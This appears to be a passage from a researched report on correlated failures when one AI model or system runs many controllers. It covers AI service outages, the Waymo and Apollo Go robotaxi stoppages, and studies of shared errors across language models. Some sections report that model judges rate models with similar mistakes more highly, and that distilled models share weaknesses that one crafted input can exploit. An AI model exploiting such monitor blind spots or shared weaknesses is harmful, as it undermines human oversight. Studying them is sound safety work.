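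A developer can roll back an update remotely only if the device can still receive instructions, and a crashed computer cannot. An AI model that runs in the developer's data centre is easier to restore, because no one has to repair each customer's equipment in person. Claude's outage on 23 November 2026 lasted 78 minutes, as long as CrowdStrike spent distributing its faulty update. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists errors across at least five current Claude models, as well as in Anthropic's apps and the connection that other companies' software uses. Anthropic deployed a fix after 18 minutes, and the service looked normal again an hour later.

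### Flaws that are already in every copy

CrowdStrike had released half of the fault, the missing input in version 7.11, through its usual staged rollout. Nothing went wrong then because no rule yet used the 21st field. The file that triggered the flaw came 142 days later. Longer stages would not have helped unless one of them had included a rule that used that field.

Anthropic's third bug had a similar history. In December 2024 its engineers found that some servers occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they made what they believed was a fix for the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

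In both cases the company itself released the trigger, so it could have released it gradually. It could not do that with a trigger from outside. For example, nobody could have limited South Australia's six voltage dips to 1% of the wind turbines as a first test. For AI controllers, an unusual market price or a faulty reading from a shared data feed could likewise reach every copy of the model at once.

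Each system needs protection against such triggers before they arrive. CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values, and the sensor checks that an input exists before reading it. The sensor check is the more general remedy because it also protects against faulty rules that nobody thought to test. An equivalent check is harder to write for an AI model, because a wrong answer may look like any other. A controller could still refuse commands outside fixed limits and fall back to a simpler program or a person.

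### When the fallback fails too

A missing answer is easier to detect than a slightly worse one, so an outage should at least trigger the fallback. Many businesses use a second AI provider as the fallback, but on the morning of 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three were affected together for 93 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected its first problem after about 34 minutes and only later recorded a second period of errors, so the true overlap may be shorter.

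Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is probably one of them. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* places in Memphis. But Anthropic cited only an infrastructure problem, and none of the companies has confirmed a link.

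ITPro also mentions a theory among users that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If they did, the morning's outages were a common-cause failure followed by a cascade, as in South Australia. But OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, and the timing could have been a coincidence.

The theory describes a real danger even if it is wrong about that day. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* warns that automatic switching and repeated requests can overload the providers that still work. Choosing an older version from the same provider would not have helped either, because IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Claude models from Opus 4.6 to the much newer Mythos 5.1 among those that failed. Ticong suggests that companies find such weaknesses in advance by temporarily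 removing their main model and checking whether staff can still finish the same task.

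## Robotaxi fleets that stopped at once: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

When an AI system passes difficult cases to people as a fallback, they can run out of capacity, just as a second AI provider can. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis sent questions to a small remote staff during the same few hours. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic on the evening of 31 March 2026.

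Each company controls its whole fleet with one driving system, so these are rare public cases of a shared system running hundreds of machines. But according to the explanations published so far, the stoppages came mostly from problems with the staff and communications that support the cars, not from the AI that drives them.

### San Francisco: more questions than the staff could answer

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights there. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo's account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But confirmation requests rose sharply and a backlog formed, so some cars waited at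 intersections for an answer and added to the congestion.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. The checks depend on few cars needing help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The workers answer requests and do not continuously monitor the cars.

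Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. At February's staffing level of 70 remote workers, each would have had about 11 of these cars to look after, even if none of them had handled cars in other cities.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, appears to have counted stops as cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. After roughly 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but sometimes too late for emergency crews. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

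Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended the service that evening. It had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

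### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published enough to reconstruct the queue. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions, but none disclosed how often remote staff have to help. The numbers in the example below are therefore invented.

A city has 600 robotaxis and 12 remote workers who answer requests from the cars. A request takes 30 seconds on average, so the 12 workers can handle 1,440 an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, which keeps the workers busy 42% of the time. If the requests arrive independently, about one in 170 has to wait, according to the standard formula for call centres. A manager might reasonably conclude that the centre has plenty of spare staff.

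During a blackout, each car sends six requests an hour, and the fleet sends 3,600. That is 2,160 more than the workers can handle in an hour, so the backlog grows by 36 requests a minute.

It does not keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. The backlog levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the workers can answer. If B is the number of cars standing still,

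6 × (600 − B) = 1,440

which gives B = 360. More than half the fleet is then stationary, and an answer takes 15 minutes instead of 30 seconds. The same calculation for other rates shows how suddenly the trouble starts.

| Requests per hour from each moving car | Cars standing still | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 12 | under 40 seconds |
| 3 | 120 | 5 minutes |
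| 6 | 360 | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 480 | 20 minutes |

Staff cope well with up to 2.4 requests per car per hour, but slightly above that threshold, more than a hundred cars are stopped in the street. A company could therefore get through several small outages without learning much about how it would handle a large one. This fits Waymo's statement that its checks had worked until the San Francisco outage, though it doesn't prove that Waymo's queue behaved this way.

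Traffic can make the shortage worse. If the stopped cars cause jams that make each situation harder to judge, so that each request takes a minute, the workers can answer only 720 an hour. At six requests per moving car, 480 cars end up stopped, and the wait for an answer is 40 minutes. The failure began with a common cause, the dark signals, but it has become a cascade because stopped cars are now creating problems for others.

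Random delays, which keep electric-car chargers from all starting at once, would help little here because they spread out a brief peak. In this example, requests exceed capacity for as long as the blackout lasts. The company would need to have 30 workers instead of 12 or reduce the number of requests.

#### Staffing for requests that arrive in groups

Requests that arrive together need more staff than the same number spread over an hour. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) worked out how many people a remote support centre needs when requests arrive in batches. The batches they consider come mainly from a proposed system in which one car sends many possible future scenes to several workers, but they note that large batches also occur in disasters.

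Knowing how often all the workers are busy is enough when requests arrive one at a time, but when they arrive in batches, a manager also needs to know how often too few workers are free to take the whole batch. If the 600 requests of a normal hour arrived in 30 batches of 20, the 12 workers could never start on a whole batch at once, even though each would be busy only 42% of the time on average.

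The size of the fluctuations can be calculated for a centre with unlimited staff, which Daw and colleagues use as a first step. If batches of size b arrive at random times and the length of a request follows an exponential distribution, then

variance of requests in progress = average × (b + 1) / 2

The average is 5 in both cases. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing around that average, is 2.2 for single requests and 7.2 for batches of 20. Staffing for the average plus two standard deviations would require about 10 workers for single requests and about 20 for batches.

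Daw and colleagues still found remote support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. That seems right for ordinary days, when those drivers would be idle most of the time. But with 600 safety drivers, no queue for help would have formed in a blackout, and remote support is more efficient because it gives up that protection.

### Who or what was at fault

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. The distinction matters for shared AI models because a more accurate driving model would not have helped much if it had kept sending the same confirmation requests.

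But the cars also shared the rule that generated those requests. Checking with a person at a dark intersection is sensible for a single car, but becomes a problem when 800 cars in one blackout do it and depend on the same staff. The data centres in Virginia had a similar problem with their rule of switching to backup power after three voltage dips.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggested that Waymo might also have managed its queue of requests badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith thought that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone, and that treating each car as independent could make such jams hard to clear.

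He also questioned whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while waiting for help should count as "level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human supervision under set conditions. He argued that level 3 might be the better label if a human driver would not have paused there.

Early reports offered another explanation, that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this in an article reposted by LightSource, attributing delays to the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity". In its later account, Waymo mentions only the spike in requests. If lost connections were the main problem, extra staff would have made little difference.

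The hotline delays are some evidence that Waymo was short of staff, because city dispatchers got through and then waited on hold. At a public hearing in March, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to cars. Both explanations may be partly true, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without records of when each request left a car and when a worker opened it.

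### Removing the question

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said it could now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the invented example, this could bring six requests an hour below the threshold of 2.4, and it would work just as well for a fleet ten times the size, whereas hiring would have to keep pace with the fleet.

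The change removes a human check from an unusual situation and makes all the cars in the area act on the same message. If the message is wrong, or some intersections are unsafe to cross as four-way stops, many cars could make the same mistake. A car without a connection might never receive the message. Waymo can test the software in a staged rollout, but a real blackout affects every car in the area at once.

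It also deals with only one kind of question. After an earthquake, cars might meet fallen cables, rubble and improvised road closures as well as dark signals. Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. A size threshold would suit the example, where the same 12 workers could easily handle a blackout for a fleet of only 200 cars.

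Waymo also promised more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. But SFCTA reports that at the hearing the company would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

### Wuhan: no published cause

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police suspected a "system failure" and reported no injuries. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, and that Baidu did not immediately comment.

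The police phrase could cover almost anything from a server fault to an error in the driving software. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on a raised section of ring road. His journey should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

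Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told the same reporter that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the stoppage, states as fact that a broken connection to the cloud triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were.

No official finding yet supports a lost connection as the cause. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in late July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still published neither the cause nor the details of its repairs. A lost connection is plausible because it would explain both the simultaneous stops and the recorded customer-service message, but that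 message is weak evidence of an engineering fault.

If the explanation is right, Waymo had too few workers to help its cars in San Francisco, whereas Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan lost contact with their remote workers, so adding more would not have helped. The remedy would be a car that can reach the roadside without outside help. According to the hundred-day article, officials completed a draft of a mandatory national standard in June with a similar requirement, that the car's own system carry out a reasonable manoeuvre when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

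The authorities acted before there was a public explanation. Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan the next day. In April, China suspended new permits for the whole industry, so companies could not add robotaxis, start trials or expand to more cities, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Two rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, said that their existing services were running normally. Their different driving systems had kept their cars moving, but the permit suspension still applied to them.

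After an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. By early August, people in three outlying districts of Wuhan could book Apollo Go cars, though users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August the company updated its terms of service to list network failures, hacking and power cuts among the risks that passengers accept when they book.

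### A good average and a blocked ambulance

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found fewer crashes. The study, described in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

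The blackout does not contradict any of this, because Waymo's crash rate counts only collisions that involve contact with its vehicle. The rate does not include the 1,593 stops or a patient's 40-minute wait for an ambulance.

One bad day would barely change the long-run injury-crash rate. In early 2026 Waymo's cars drove a little over four million miles a week, or about 0.6 million a day, which is 0.2% of the 271.3 million miles. If the fleet had ten times its usual number of injury crashes on one day, the long-run rate would rise by only about 2%.

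At four million miles a week, the difference between the two rates is about 12 fewer injury crashes every week, so a city that banned robotaxis because of one blackout could easily end up with more injured people. But a fire department can't use the average crash rate to work out how many cars might block its route on the night of an earthquake. It would need to know the largest number likely to stop at the same time, and how quickly they could move.

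US regulators have begun to treat this as a separate problem. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the national road safety agency, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). His examples included cars that had blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

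The same article reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June because a flaw in the driving software itself meant they could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving. That flaw could affect a car only when it reached such a closure, whereas a blackout puts hundreds of cars in the same unusual situation within minutes.

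## How often language models make the same mistakes, and whether using several helps

Controllers that run on one AI model share its flaws, as the cars in a robotaxi fleet do, but controllers that run on different models may also make similar mistakes. Error correlation measures how strongly failures coincide. Researchers have estimated it for language models in several ways, and their estimates differ partly because they disagree about how often unrelated models should be expected to fail together.

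### The spread that an average hides

Suppose that n controllers face the same situations, that each fails in a share p of them, and that r is the correlation between the failures of any two. The share of controllers that fail in a given situation then has

mean = p

variance = p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/n]

One controller's failures have a variance of p(1 − p), and the failures of any two have a covariance of rp(1 − p). The formula gives the variance of the average over n controllers, which is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n².

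Suppose each controller fails with probability p, and the correlation between two controllers' failures is r. When one controller has failed, the chance that a second has failed too is p + r(1 − p). If p is 1%, that chance is 1% when r is 0 and 50.5% when r is 0.5.

| r | Chance that a second controller has failed too | Average share failing | Standard deviation, 100 controllers | Standard deviation, 10,000 controllers |
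|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The average does not change. Adding controllers reduces the variation from independent failures, but it has almost no effect once r is 0.3, because the term (1 − r)/n is already tiny and r does not shrink as n grows.

An operator can't tell from a grid's average frequency where a problem is, but can find it by measuring each region separately. Neither the average failure rate of a group of controllers nor any single controller's record shows whether they tend to fail together. To learn that, an operator would need a record of how all the controllers behaved in the same situations.

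Even r does not show how likely all the controllers are to fail together. Two groups of 100 controllers can both have p at 1% and r at 0.3 but fail in different ways. In the first, one situation in 31 is difficult, and about 31 controllers fail in it. In the second, all 100 fail in one situation in 330, and otherwise each fails independently about 0.7% of the time. Only the second group has a realistic chance of losing all 100 at once. On the earlier grid with 100 AI-controlled plants, that loss would make the frequency fall at 1.3 Hz per second, compared with 0.4 Hz per second for losing 31.

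### The same wrong answers

On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two models that err at random will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. That figure comes from 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the rate was 42%. Chance would give about 13% there, because most of the questions had ten options.

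Pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions, and so did pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those shared features. One pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, so a customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An undisclosed common origin would explain the agreement, but nobody has shown one.

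The 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens and is not a value of r. It still matters for physical equipment, where opposite mistakes can cancel. If one battery controller wrongly charges while another wrongly discharges, the effect on the grid may be small, but if both wrongly charge, the errors add up.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer ranked them with a language model picked at random from a set, about 20% got no interview. As in the formula, adding more decision-makers helped little once their errors were correlated.

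A study of forecasting comes closer to measuring r. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions about world events to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that value, averaging the three models would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

However, 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome (0 or 1) is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if their only shared flaw were caution. The figure also doesn't account for some events being harder to foresee than others.

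Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to remove the agreement that comes from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The paper's measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity also rose with accuracy in this comparison. Results from a few models with an unusual architecture gave little sign that a different design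 would make models less similar.

Shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who plans to have a second model check the first. In tests, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model's true score was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

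#### Weaknesses inherited from a teacher

Models from different companies can become alike through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. An attack here is an input slightly altered to cause a wrong or unsafe output. If one altered input breaks 17 of 20 models, those models share a weakness, whereas if it takes 17 inputs to break them, their weaknesses are separate.

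In a small test, the researchers took 20 models of varied design that recognise handwritten digits and trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. After that, it took far fewer attacks to break 85% of the group, but attacks on single models succeeded about as often as before, so testing the models one at a time would have missed the change. The paper reports the same tendency in language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude Opus model. The attackers in these tests had full access to the models, so the results are more relevant to sabotage than to accidents.

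### Hard questions also make models agree

Some of the agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, each gets 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group. Across all 1,000 questions, they will still be wrong together more often than chance would predict, because both miss most of the hard ones.

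| Questions | Errors by each model | Questions both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 40 | 2 |
| 200 hard | 160 | 128 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 130 |

Each model is wrong on 20% of the 1,000 questions, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 40 of them. They are both wrong on 130, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.56, although the models have nothing in common except the exam.

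Ghanem (2026) sets out the general rule in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security. Eckhardt and Lee developed the rule for programs written by people. The chance that two systems both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between their failure rates across inputs. In the example, the product is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.09, so the chance that both fail is 0.13.

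Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct response = Φ(a × ability + d)

Φ turns any number into a probability, d sets how easy the item is, and a sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Letting d vary from item to item removed most of the unexplained correlation on HELM and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models. Some unexplained correlation remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models formed clusters that roughly matched their developers and model families.

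But this correction can remove too much. The method estimates which items are hard from the models' own errors, so in a group of similar models, a shared blind spot looks the same as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent, and their correlation showed up only after the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that nearly every model picks counts as a difficult item. The correction can then treat the agreement that Kim and colleagues set out to measure as a result of difficulty.

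Jo and colleagues accept this, and prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether the HELM models are independent or so alike that the data cannot be used to detect it. Goel and colleagues had checked whether models were more similar on harder questions, found only a slight increase, and concluded that difficulty was not an important cause. The two papers tested for difficulty in different ways, so neither result refutes the other.

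The dispute matters to a grid operator mainly because it affects the remedy. If 100 plants shut down, the grid loses the same 5 GW whether the cause is a common flaw or a situation that is hard for every model. Adding a second model can help when the first has a flaw, but not when both models get the situation wrong.

### Programs that vote

Engineers asked whether variety helps long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

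Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification but had AI write the programs. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed a test of 200 cases. On a million further cases, 27 of the 48 made no mistakes. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

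The 21 programs that failed at least once make 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many made the same geometry mistake. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The specification was also ambiguous about how to compare angles, which led to a few other errors, much as inverter makers had misread one line in a NERC standard. Changing the programming language or the coding tool did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs.

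Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three, 17,296 in all, and call the result the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Leaving that program out would have lowered the average for single programs to about 173 without any voting. The 11 accepted programs from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, never failed. An operator who had found the best tool and used it everywhere would have done better than one who mixed tools and took a vote.

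A larger study reached a similar conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, then compared the benefit of voting with the benefit expected if failures were independent.

| Programs in the vote | Average reliability | Share of the possible gain achieved |
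|---|---|---|
| One | 0.88 | – |
| Five, from at least two models | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Five, all from one model | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Mixing models captured more of the possible gain, but groups from a single model were more reliable, probably because the better models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening and so made up more of the single-model groups. Variety among weaker models helped less than using better models. Prompting the same model differently, for instance by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

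Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, but most of the difference may come from the number of tests. Their score for coincidence rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases. The score depends on how many tests there are, and each problem had about 21 edge cases and 10 ordinary tests. That alone would raise the score from 2.0 to about 3.0. If failures do coincide more on edge cases, that would be a problem for grids, where unusual situations are the dangerous ones.

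They found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. This seems to conflict with the work of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, who found that more accurate models make more similar errors. The results may differ because exams and programming tasks differ. It would be unwise to assume that the next generation of models will be either more or less alike in their errors.

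### Missing data

*Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), explains when separately trained models can avoid failing together. It analyzes how often several models trained on one dataset all get the same case wrong.

A model sometimes gets a case wrong because of chance in its training, such as the random numbers it started from. Another model trained with different random numbers may then get the case right. For a class of stable training methods, the paper proves that the chance of every model failing shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows. But if the dataset contains nothing like the case, all the models can fail on it, however many there are.

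A larger dataset is less likely to miss a rare event. If one kind of event makes up one in 10,000 records, a dataset of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 takes about seven times as many records. Before the South Australian blackout, every set of test records may well have lacked a case of six voltage dips in two minutes. Five models trained on such records would have been no better prepared for it than one.

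### The case made about hiring

The best-known argument against a shared algorithm holds even without rare events. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked person left on its list.

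In a simple case, one candidate is far better than the rest, and any ranking that does not put that candidate first puts them far down. Each firm's staff put the best candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time.

| Rankings used | Chance that either firm hires the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own staff | 75% |
| One uses its staff, the other the algorithm | 85% |
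| Both use the algorithm | 70% |

When both firms use the algorithm, the second has no independent chance to spot someone the first overlooked. Still, neither firm wants to drop it, because a firm that alone went back to its own staff would see its chance of hiring the best candidate fall from 35% to 32.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the staff are, if the rankings meet two fairly natural conditions.

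*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most welfare such a hiring market can lose and concludes that the shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In the example, the best arrangement is only about 1.2 times as good as the one the firms end up with.

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan begin with the fear that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, using more algorithms may change who is left without a job, but not how many people are.

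They also argue that varied algorithms would not really be independent, because their training data overlaps. A single algorithm can also combine many others. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they shared an algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate. Firms did slightly worse with separate estimates, and worse still with an ordinary shared algorithm. They admit that building the averaging algorithm may be too expensive in practice.

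The objection they take most seriously is that if everyone sees the same results and always picks what looks best, a good option that has an unlucky start may never get another try. In another simulation, groups that did not share results were collectively more likely to produce the evidence that identified the better of two options.

### From exams and job applications to controllers

The models in these studies answered exam questions, forecast events, ranked applicants, classified images or wrote programs, and none was tested as a controller. Nobody has yet published a comparable measurement for models that run power plants or vehicles, so the values of r above are at best rough guides.

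In a test, every model also gets the same question, whereas two controllers often face different situations. If they face the same one a share s of the time, and unrelated ones otherwise, then

r in service = s × r in the test

If identical copies meet the same situation 30% of the time (s = 30%), their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Replacing them with different models that have a test correlation of 0.6 would lower it to 0.18. Keeping the copies but giving each plant its own sensors, so that s fell to 10%, would lower it to 0.1. Separate inputs can therefore reduce the correlation as much as separate models. But s can rise close to 1 in a storm or a blackout, when coincident failures do the most damage.

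An operator with five models could run each one in a fifth of the controllers, or run all five in every controller and have them vote. Suppose 100 controllers face the same situation and each model fails 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| | One model everywhere | Five models, 20 controllers each | Five models vote in every controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
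| 20 or more fail | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 20 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| All 100 fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100,000 |

Dividing the plants among five models makes medium-sized failures five times as common and large ones almost impossible. This helps a grid that can survive losing 20 plants but not 100, and hurts one that cannot survive losing 20. Having the models vote looks even better, if there is time to run all five before acting.

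A modest correlation between the models' failures removes much of this benefit. Suppose that all five models fail in one situation in 1,000, which gives a correlation of about 0.1 between any two. All 100 controllers then fail together in at least one situation in 1,000 under either arrangement. That is a tenth of the rate with one model, but a hundred times the table's figure for voting and ten million times its figure for dividing up the models.

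Hedden and Raghavan argue that varied algorithms are less independent than they look, and this applies well to infrastructure controllers. So does their case for combining several algorithms into one, although every controller would then also share the voting program and the sensors it relies on. They also point out that faults are easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many, and the quick correction of the inverters after the Blue Cut fire supports this.

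Their reply about the fixed number of jobs does not apply to plants. A job that one applicant loses by mistake goes to another, but nobody gains in the same way when a plant shuts down by mistake, and the number of failures is not fixed. Losing 100 plants at once also does far more harm than losing one plant on each of 100 days.

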